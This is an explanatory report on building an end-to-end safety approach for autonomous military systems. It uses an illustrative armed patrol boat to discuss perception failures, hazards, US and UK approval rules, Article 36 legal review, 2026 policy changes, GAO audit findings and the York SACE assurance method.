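# Designing an end-to-end safety approach for autonomous defence systems

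## What has to be kept safe, and from what

An autonomous defence system is a military machine that senses its surroundings, interprets them, decides what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. Armed forces use these machines in the air, on land and at sea, for tasks ranging from watching a coastline to intercepting attacks. People still set the task and usually supervise it. Some of the machines carry weapons, but Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For safety, a system's behaviour matters more than its label, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*.

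An end-to-end safety approach is a single safety process that covers every step from sensor to action and the system's whole life, from first concept to withdrawal. (Machine-learning engineers also use "end-to-end" in a different sense, for a single neural network that goes from raw input to final output.) No one has a complete method for it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of about thirty specialists, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. The main difficulties it lists include unpredictable surroundings and components whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

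### From sensing to acting

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) describes an autonomous system as a machine that repeats a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors measure properties of the surroundings, such as air pressure. Software then works out what the sensors can't measure directly. For example, an aircraft derives its altitude from air pressure, with corrections for temperature and weather. The sensed and derived facts make up the world model, which is the system's internal picture of its surroundings. The system uses this model to choose a course of action that serves its purpose, then acts. The action changes the surroundings, the sensors register the change, and the cycle starts again.

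This is useful for safety because it separates failures where a false world model makes a sensible decision dangerous from failures where the decision is bad even though the world model is perfect.

London's driverless Docklands Light Railway has run for years with a good safety record, but barriers keep people off its tracks and signals control the other trains. McDermid and colleagues see the hard cases as systems that work in complex, changing or only partly visible surroundings, towards goals that nobody has fully specified. A person driving from York to London fills in the missing details on the way, whereas a machine has to get them from its designers or from data.

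Autonomous systems increasingly rely on software trained from data, which changes what engineers can check. In conventional software, engineers write down what the system should do, break that into precise requirements, and test each piece of code against its own requirement. In machine learning, developers don't write down what a fishing boat looks like. They supply a large set of examples, such as labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the UK's defence laboratory, explains that the training data express the requirements only in part, so there is no complete specification to check the result against. Automated testing is also harder, because a tester who wants to run a million new images needs the right answer for each one and has no formula to compute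 it. When a test fails, it can be hard to tell what to change.

There is also a gap between the concepts engineers use, such as a hull, a wake or people on deck, and the patterns of pixels the network processes, which may not correspond to any of them. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, call this the "semantic gap". They add that engineers have theories of how ordinary hardware and software fail, which indicate what to test, but no comparable theory for learned models. A particular worry is out-of-distribution input, which is sensor data unlike the data a learned component was trained on. The component still produces an answer, which may look no different from a good one.

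### A patrol boat as an example

*The Republic of Singapore Navy’s Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised* (2025), a fact sheet from Singapore's defence ministry, describes uncrewed boats 16.9 metres long that have patrolled since January 2025 in waters with more than 1,000 vessels a day. A rules-based program steers them clear of other traffic according to the international collision regulations. Two remote operators can run a boat, and they issue any warnings. The ministry reports no collisions in 12 million km of simulated running, and no need for human intervention in over 1,000 hours of autonomous operation at sea. The sea trials are stronger evidence than the simulations, but 1,000 hours is only about six weeks of continuous running for one boat.

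The example boat is fictional but similar to these, and every figure for it is illustrative. It patrols the approaches to a naval harbour among fishing boats, ferries and yachts, and meets about two other craft an hour. Its top speed is 15 m/s, or 29 knots. It looks for craft that behave suspiciously, follows them and relays warnings. It also carries a gun that may fire only at a target a person has authorised.

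The boat's sensors are radar, cameras, satellite navigation and a receiver for ships' identification signals. A partly learned perception component turns their output into a world model of which craft are nearby, what they are and where they are heading. A planner computes the route and any avoiding turns, and a controller converts the route into rudder and throttle commands. A radio link connects the boat to a supervisor ashore. A safety monitor, a simpler and separately built component between the planner and the machinery, checks commands while the boat runs and limits or replaces unsafe ones. This technique is called runtime assurance. When the monitor rejects a command, it substitutes the backup manoeuvre, a prepared action that returns the boat to a safe state.

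The designers also have to define the operating domain, which is the range of sea states, visibility, traffic and other conditions in which the boat is meant to be safe. The safe operating concept then describes how the boat stays safe in normal running, in difficult conditions such as a sudden squall, and after failures such as a lost radio link.

### Who can come to harm, and how

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. The boat at full speed with an undetected craft ahead is in a hazardous state, even if the other craft moves away before they collide. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the US Defense Department's AI office, defines risk as a combination of the severity of the harm and its probability. The risk left after all safeguards is the residual risk, which a named authority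 must accept or refuse, ideally based on a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

Collision is the most ordinary harm, and civilian traffic is exposed to it. In August 2024 an autonomous vessel belonging to NOAA, the US ocean agency, collided with a 45-foot pleasure craft near Monroe, Michigan, and the two were towed ashore still joined together (NOAA, 2024). An uncrewed boat can also hurt the people on its own side who launch, tow, refuel and arm it. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat in a US Navy test had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Crewed vessels are an imperfect benchmark because they also have collisions. *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small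 Boat*, from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, concerns a cutter with 21 people aboard that collided with a 23-foot boat off Puerto Rico in 2022.

Weapon accidents can happen with no enemy or target present. A gun can go off while technicians load it, or a fire can reach the ammunition. The people most likely to be harmed are the maintenance team and the crew of any ship alongside.

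An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, such as civilians or friendly forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a border patrol system that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire, or advises its operators to do so. One stated purpose of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is to make the failures that cause such engagements rarer and less damaging. The 2012 version of the directive, as DefenceTalk quotes it, also included excessive collateral damage in the definition, so an attack on the intended target could qualify if it did too much harm around it.

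An autonomous weapon can also do harm by failing to protect people. The US directive has a category of supervised autonomous weapons that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for slower responses. If such a weapon holds its fire when a missile is on its way, the people it defends may die, so "when in doubt, do nothing" cannot serve as a general safety rule. *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2018) describes the same problem in an imaginary machine that reads medical scans. The machine can order treatment, give the all-clear or ask for another scan, and each choice does some harm when it is wrong.

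### Safety, security, lawfulness and effectiveness

Safety here means freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property and surroundings. Three related qualities need separate treatment.

Security means protection against deliberate interference. Alexander and colleagues note that a system must be secure to be safe, but that adding a security feature can make a safe system unsafe. On the example boat, encryption stops an intruder from sending false commands, but if the keys no longer match, it also blocks the supervisor's genuine order to stop.

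Whether an attack is lawful depends on how people use the system as well as how it works. If an operator knowingly authorises an attack on a civilian fishing boat and the gun hits it, the attack is unlawful even though nothing has malfunctioned. A lawful attack can still injure bystanders, because the law of war permits some collateral damage. The US directive accordingly lists the law of war, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement as separate obligations.

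Effectiveness is how far the system achieves its mission, and it can conflict with safety. A patrol boat that never leaves harbour is very safe but cannot patrol. Navigation lights protect the traffic around the boat but also show an enemy where it is. Kapusta and colleagues count damage to "mission outcomes" as a form of harm, which makes effectiveness part of safety. That makes some sense for a weapon that defends a crew, but it is risky as a general definition because it allows a programme to trade a fisherman's life against a patrol schedule within a single score.

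These qualities are distinct but can still be examined together. Defence reviews of safety, cybersecurity, performance and ethics, however, "traditionally operate in isolation", Kapusta and colleagues write. They describe a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy the safety board, while the security testers look only for familiar software weaknesses. Neither group notices that a doctored image could make the robot perform a dangerous manoeuvre.

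### How parts that pass their tests fail together

The same thing can happen inside the machine without an attacker. Suppose the example boat is heading into a low sun at 15 m/s (all numbers here are illustrative). A small wooden fishing boat with a faint radar echo and no transponder is drifting ahead. The perception component passed its acceptance test, which required it to detect small craft at 300 m or more in 99 out of 100 encounters. This encounter is the exception, because glare prevents the component from detecting the fishing boat until it is 150 m away.

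The planner also passed its tests. In every simulated run, the testers placed the other craft in the world model at 300 m, which left 20 seconds for an avoiding turn that takes 14. In this case only 10 seconds are left. The world model showed open water until the other craft was detected, so nothing in the planner's input required a lower speed.

The supervisor's display ashore raises an alarm when a tracked craft comes too close or a sensor reports a fault. This display also works as specified, but for most of the approach it shows a clear sea because there is no track yet and the camera has no fault. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how people who watch a highly reliable system for long periods lose attention and become less sensitive to abnormal signals. When the alarm sounds, the supervisor needs perhaps eight seconds to take in the picture and react, and the radio link takes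 the other two.

Every part has met its specification. The fault is that the planning team assumed every craft would be in the world model by the time it was 300 m away, while the perception team had promised this only 99 times in 100. At two encounters an hour, that means about one late detection every 50 hours at sea. Most will be harmless because most craft are not dead ahead, but over thousands of hours some of the craft detected late will be dead ahead.

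*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that proving a component correct proves nothing about how components interact. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly criticises methods that study the failure of parts, because they miss failures that emerge only in the whole system. Troubitsyna and colleagues even call a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component a contradiction in terms. The boat example supports these arguments. A better detector would help, but looking at the detector alone would miss another remedy, which is to cap speed at 10 m/s in glare. The boat would then take 15 seconds to cover 150 m, which is enough time to turn if turning takes no longer at the lower speed.

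Extra safeguards help only if they fail for different reasons. If the safety monitor reads the same camera as the perception component, glare blinds both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

### What defence adds

Most of this would also be true of a ferry or a delivery robot, but a defence system has an opponent who learns. The US directive requires weapons to work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. Ordinary failure statistics are less reliable against such an opponent. If an enemy discovers that the boat detects small craft late when they come out of the sun, it will attack from that direction, and a one-in-a-hundred lapse will become the usual case. An enemy can also exploit caution, and Dstl warns that an opponent could game a purely "benevolent" design. If a patrol boat always gave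 way, a few fishing boats could herd it off its station.

Representative data are scarce because wars are rare and the next one will differ from the last. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a military AI can do well in development and then meet entirely new data patterns in a real conflict. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a subtler problem that can arise when developers train a system on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning then fits the system more closely to Europe, and its performance elsewhere can fall without anyone noticing.

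Many machines are safe once their power is cut, but a vehicle's safety also depends on where it stops. Dstl points out that a stationary vehicle is safe in a parking space but may not be in the middle lane of a motorway. Reuters also described a Navy test off California in July 2025 in which one autonomous boat stalled and another smashed into its side and vaulted over its deck. In wartime, a motionless boat is also easy to capture or sink, and it leaves a gap in whatever it was guarding. The example boat therefore needs several backup manoeuvres and a sound way to choose among them.

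Secrecy makes these accidents harder to learn from. After the cutter collision off Puerto Rico, investigators published their findings and urged the Coast Guard to fit voyage data recorders across its cutter fleet. The California collision, by contrast, became public because Reuters obtained videos. An unnamed source attributed that accident and the towing accident to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. Designers elsewhere may be about to combine the same kinds of components, and they have little more than the source's account to work from.

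## Find out which rules apply and who may accept the risk

Before a project team designs anything, it needs to know which rules its system must satisfy and who can approve or refuse it. Both depend on the country and on what the system does. The example boat comes under ordinary safety rules because it can run someone down, under weapons rules because it carries a gun, and under AI policy because it uses machine learning for part of its perception. Different offices are responsible for these rules, and in the United States several of the rules were changing in 2026.

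### How the US directive classifies a weapon

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed patrol boat, no matter how autonomous the boat is.

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but "any boat of this model" does not. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, and choose the moment to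 fire.

The example boat's gun looks semi-autonomous because it may fire only at a target a person has authorised, but authorising a target is a little weaker than selecting it. If the software picks one craft out of twenty and the supervisor has four seconds to press a button, the supervisor has authorised the target, but it is debatable who selected it. The directive requires that the operator keep control over the selection, but sets no minimum for the time or information the operator must have.

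Suppose the navy also wants the gun to shoot down incoming drones without waiting for a person. The boat then has an autonomous mode, and the directive treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous. The boat could still avoid the most demanding approval process, because the directive exempts weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels if an operator supervises them and they engage only materiel (equipment). The matching exemption for crewed ships and bases covers only very fast or massed attacks. Neither exemption has a rule for equipment with people aboard, such as a crewed speedboat. A project that expects to encounter such a target should get a written answer early on whether the exemption applies.

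### The senior review and the duty to test

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. In smaller programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, while changes are still fairly cheap. Fielding includes the operational use of prototypes, so even an experimental boat needs the second approval before it is used in operations.

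At the development stage, the officials look mainly at the design and the plans. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or consult an operator. Its design and planned use must account for risks to people and things that aren't targets. There must also be a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the officials look for demonstrated results, including results from tests against realistic enemy action. Operators must understand the system's limits, and there must be a way to detect changes in its surroundings, input data or use. Engineers must also show that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour discovered later.

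An approval covers a particular version of a weapon. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. This rule is hard to apply to learned software. Retraining the boat's detector on a month of new harbour images literally changes the algorithm, but the directive has no test for when such a change becomes substantial. It makes sense to agree on a threshold with the reviewers before the first update.

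It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. The deputy secretary of defence can waive it in cases of urgent military need. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through it, according to Breaking Defense. The outlet reasoned that either no programme had the features that trigger the review, or those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive.

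Exempt weapons still have to pass verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and, after the initial operational tests, check that each further change has left the critical safety features intact. The directive also requires tests for every new operating state, which for the boat might be patrolling, following another craft or waiting for a lost radio link to return. A change in how the boat moves between states may mean testing the whole boat again. The late detection in glare might not trigger new tests, because the boat stays in its patrolling state and only the light changes. A separate duty to monitor changes in the operating environment is a better safeguard in that case.

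Every weapon under the directive must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each shot, though people often read the directive that way. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth. The wording is flexible, but "appropriate" has no definition, so two reviewers can assess the same boat and disagree without either misreading the text.

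The directive similarly gives no number for how much risk is acceptable. Programmes must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and the definition expressly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. The directive only makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include minimum thresholds. The project therefore has to propose a figure and persuade someone to accept it.

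### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, so projects can only design to the 2023 text. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before. The annual reviews may matter more than whether the deadline was met, because a boat that takes four years to build would go through about four reviews of its main rule.

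The January 2026 AI strategy also encourages speed. It calls for an "AI-first" force across the department and for measuring new AI capabilities by their effect on the mission, and it sets new timelines for AI development. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the strategy also requires the department's AI office to align existing AI policy with it. So guidance may change even if nobody has formally withdrawn it.

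Congress has considered putting some of the rules into law, where a defence secretary couldn't rewrite them alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review process into law and partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise the system and to intervene or stop it, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The system would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

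The committee's most useful idea for safety engineers may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would let builders learn from accidents like the collision off California without relying on press reports. The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves it more freedom over the details. Both versions were still proposals in early December, while Congress worked on the bill, and the Arms Control Association described the Senate text's prospects as uncertain. A project still loses little by building in the logging and the means of intervention now, since the boat needs both for its own safety case.

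The chain of command is changing too. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems who would report directly to top leadership. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service is to set up a component command under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

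The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Vincent obtained an internal memo of 30 November that sets targets of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Congress must authorise the command, although according to the memo the secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law.

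The command's planned "service-like authorities" matter for safety because they could let it both build and use uncrewed systems. Under the 2023 directive, the services develop and test weapons, and most combatant commanders only use them, in the ways they were designed, tested and approved for. Special Operations Command is a precedent for combining the roles, since the directive already gives it a developer's duties. But a commander who wants boats in the water by a certain date is poorly placed to judge whether they are ready, so a project under such a command should have someone outside the command sign off the test results.

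### What auditors found

Alongside the weapons directive, the Pentagon has a broader policy, Responsible AI, for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. In *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, 14 October 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how well the policy works.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer provides policy and guidance for the whole department, and the services and agencies carry it out. This officer reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, but now reports to the lower-ranking under secretary for research and engineering. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, and 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

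The department authorised ten posts for its central Responsible AI team in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled as of February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates Responsible AI work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, while the council wasn't meeting, four parts of the department had problems that they thought collaboration would have eased. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating its tasks under the 2022 plan.

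GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, for purposes including automatic target recognition. Nine had set up oversight bodies through their guidance or had begun to. Six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. Seven expected the system's output to be monitored continuously after deployment, and three didn't know whether it would be monitored at all. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, a set of six broad commitments from 2021. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction, which may partly explain the mismatch.

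Ten projects out of at least 378 can't represent the whole department, and GAO doesn't treat them as representative. Some were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have settled its monitoring yet. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so it can't show the effect of the new emphasis on speed. The answers on monitoring are still a bad sign, because a system that nobody watches after deployment can end up operating in conditions its testers didn't cover. A team that hasn't planned for monitoring also probably hasn't designed the boat to record the data that monitoring requires.

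Bot Mutiny also reports two practical complaints from the survey. An Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms, and a Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks. Contracts and budgets can fix both problems, but only if someone raises them before the project team signs with a supplier.

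GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the workforce. The Pentagon agreed with both but had carried out neither by 22 October. An earlier GAO recommendation, for a timeline to define and identify the department's AI workforce, was also still open in September 2025.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

In the United States, system safety rules, including Military Standard 882E, determine who may accept the ordinary risk that the boat hits a yacht. The directive and the Responsible AI policy do not cover this. The standard grades risks by severity and probability, and a more senior person must accept a higher-graded risk. A programme manager may accept low and medium risks, a programme executive officer serious ones, and the service's acquisition executive high ones. A representative of the system's future users must also agree to serious and high risks. The officials who accept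 the risk belong to the organisation that buys the equipment, while the boat's crew ashore and the fishermen around it bear the consequences.

The United Kingdom gives more of the responsibility to the people who run the activity. Its system is a response to the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise and that it was very unclear who in the organisation was responsible for what. The armed forces then introduced duty holders, who are named senior people personally accountable for risks to life in the activities they control. A duty holder must be satisfied that each risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Duty holders refer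 risks beyond their authority to the next level up, and ultimately to the head of the service.

A duty holder relies on two kinds of assurance. Engineers and suppliers show that the equipment is "safe to operate" through its design, manufacture and maintenance. The operating units show that they "operate safely", with trained people working within the equipment's limits. These responsibilities are fairly easy to separate on a crewed patrol boat, where the shipyard answers for the hull and engine and the captain for keeping a proper lookout.

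On the example boat the lookout is software, so a skill that the navy used to establish by training and examining sailors becomes a property of the equipment. The duty holder ashore still carries the risk but can no longer judge the lookout by watching a watchkeeper at work. Responsibilities can also get lost between engineers and operators. If the engineers treat the speed cap in glare as an operating instruction and the operators assume that the software enforces it, both groups can complete their half of the assurance on paper while the boat does 15 m/s into the sun. Someone therefore has to write down which group is responsible for each limit.

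Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, sets policy for AI in general, including AI in unarmed systems. It turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties for projects and makes a responsible AI senior officer in each major defence organisation answerable for following them. The policy works alongside the duty holder system, so an ethical approval for the boat's perception software does not replace a duty holder's acceptance of the collision risk.

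In an October 2025 notice, the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, advised projects to lower the criticality of their AI components by design. A component's criticality is the amount of harm its failure can cause. If the example boat relies only on its learned detector to avoid collisions, the detector needs extremely strong evidence, which nobody knows how to produce in full. If a conventional radar monitor can also slow or turn the boat, and the boat is already going slowly in poor visibility, a missed detection is less likely to kill anyone, and weaker evidence about the detector may be enough.

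This advice binds only aircraft projects. Its reasoning also applies to boats, but with a limit. The wooden fishing boat in the glare example has a faint radar echo, so the conventional monitor may miss it too. Then the designers can reduce the detector's criticality only by giving up some speed, and therefore some of the patrol. The duty holder should make that trade knowingly, rather than have engineers make it for them.

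### Legal review and the UN talks

A weapon can pass safety approval and still be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The review must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon fails if, for example, its users can't direct it at a specific military target. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

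Article 36 does not set a method for the review or require states to publish the result. Reviewers can assess a conventional gun largely by its ammunition, range and accuracy. The gun on the example boat may have passed such a review years ago, but its combination with software that identifies craft is new. To judge whether the two together can tell a smuggler's boat from a fishing boat, the lawyers need the engineers' error rates and the test conditions. They also need to know about updates, because a retrained detector can make different mistakes from the one they reviewed. Even after a favourable review, the commander must judge whether each attack is lawful.

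States don't agree on what human involvement the law requires. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", British policy uses "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", and NATO's principles use "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A boat that serves in a multinational force may have to meet all of these standards. They overlap a good deal, but "control" suggests a continuing ability to intervene, while a commander can exercise "judgment" before the boat leaves harbour.

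Governments have discussed a common rule on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Since 2023 an expert group has had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any resulting treaty would still need ratification and would bind only the states that joined. A project starting at the end of 2026 therefore has no dedicated international treaty to design to, only national rules and existing humanitarian law.

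### Do the rules slow fielding or make it possible?

Hegseth made the bluntest case for speed in a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR. He called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable, and described military AI as a race in which moving too slowly is a greater risk to the country than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. His argument deserves a serious answer because if a defence against drones arrives a year late, the people it would have protected are exposed for that year, and any harm they suffer from the delay won't appear in accident reports.

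But there is little evidence that the autonomous weapons directive causes such delays, since no weapon had needed senior review by 2019. Officials may have avoided autonomy because they feared the review, or because they believed in a human-in-the-loop rule that doesn't exist. In that case, clarifying the directive would help more than loosening it. Tan similarly argues for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of software from sensor to shot as a weapon system in its own right. The glare example at least partly supports this idea, because the fault lay between components that had each passed their own tests.

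The argument that rules make fielding possible is that commanders need to trust a boat, and will leave it tied up if they don't know when it can fail. The Pentagon's 2022 plan similarly presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. GAO's findings give this some support, since respondents wanted more expertise and coordination, and some of their difficulties arose while the coordinating council wasn't meeting. However, these are a few officials' accounts, and nobody in the survey measured how many months a review adds or saves.

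Accidents can also limit where forces may operate. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 12 June about the risks of a hurried rewrite of the directive. He argued that friendly fire or civilian deaths could lead host countries to restrict American bases or overflight, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. For the example boat, a collision with a ferry could stop patrols in that harbour for far longer than a review would have taken.

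Other critics think the rules are too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of these weapons. The directive's waiver, broad exemptions and undefined term "appropriate" partly support that criticism. A project could comply fully and still produce a weapon that few people outside the department would consider well controlled.

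AI developers are now also a party to the dispute. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept any lawful use of their models, and the January strategy calls for models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Under the June memorandum, as summarised by Small Wars Journal (2026), agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the policy, and contracts must prohibit vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk in a dispute over the limits the company set on military use. On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge.

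The Pentagon is right on one safety point, that a supplier able to switch off a boat's perception from its own offices is a common-cause failure for the whole fleet. Governments also normally decide which lawful missions to undertake. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model becomes unreliable, and it can use that knowledge to set a limit on use, like the load limit on a crane. "Any lawful use" covers much more than the uses for which there is evidence of safety. The contract for the example boat can address both concerns by denying the supplier a remote off switch and requiring it to state in writing the conditions in which it tested the component and where the component failed.

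### Decisions for the example boat

The table follows the American route and gives the British equivalent where the difference is important. The boat and its figures are illustrative.

| Decision | Who takes it | Evidence that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gun need senior review? | The service that owns the boat, which should record an exemption before formal development and again before fielding | Every firing mode, who selects the target in each, and whether the target could be a person |
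| May development begin on an autonomous firing mode outside the exemptions? | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The design for human judgment, limits of time and area, protection of bystanders, a test plan and a preliminary legal review |
| Is the weapon lawful? | The service's legal reviewers; in the UK, the defence ministry's reviewers under Article 36 | Intended targets and waters, identification errors by type of craft, and the conditions of each test |
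| Is the remaining collision risk acceptable? | Programme manager, programme executive officer or acquisition executive, depending on the risk grade; in the UK, the duty holder | The 1 in 100 small craft not detected by 300 m, the 14-second turn, results in glare, and the effect of a 10 m/s speed cap |
| May the boat enter service? | The owning service, plus the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman if senior review applies | Whole-boat test results, operator training records, a completed legal review and a working monitoring scheme |
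| May it sail today? | The local commander, within the limits set at approval | Forecast visibility, sea state and traffic, the condition of sensors and radio link, and a trained supervisor on duty |
| May it fire at this craft? | The authorised operator, under the commander's rules of engagement | The identification and its basis, what else is nearby, and how much time remains to decide |
| May a software update go aboard? | The owning service, with a new senior review if a reviewed weapon changes substantially | What changed, repeat tests of the safety features, and the threshold agreed for a substantial change |

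## Set the operating limits and find the hazards

Nearly every decision in that table depends on knowing where the boat can work and what can go wrong there. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of York method for establishing both. SACE has eight phases, which run alongside an organisation's ordinary safety process. Teams repeat the phases several times, because a late discovery about a sensor can change the limits they wrote at the start. Each phase also produces part of the safety case.

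| Phase | What it produces | Nearest conventional practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A list of what the system does by itself, the operating domain and a set of operating scenarios | Limits in an operating manual |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | A list of situations in which a particular decision would be dangerous | A hazard list, without the machine's own decisions |
| 3. Safe operating concept | A definition of "sufficiently safe", safety requirements for the whole system, and tighter limits for faults and bad conditions | Safety requirements and degraded modes |
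| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each level of the design, with reasons why they preserve the intent of the level above | The same |
| 5. Design | The design, a log of the main choices and an independent review | The same |
| 6. Hazardous failures | An analysis of how the chosen design can fail, with remedies | Failure analysis, without prompts for perception and decision errors |
| 7. Operation outside the domain | A way to recognise the boundary, cross it safely and keep risk low beyond it | None |
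| 8. Verification | A strategy, a plan, a log and results | The same, over a much smaller range of situations |

Only phase 7 has no real counterpart for a crewed boat. A crewed boat also has limits in its manual, but the captain notices when the weather is turning and is still on board if the boat gets caught in bad weather. The decision analysis in phase 2 is also largely new, because the crew make those decisions on a conventional boat. The remaining phases are familiar work that autonomy makes harder.

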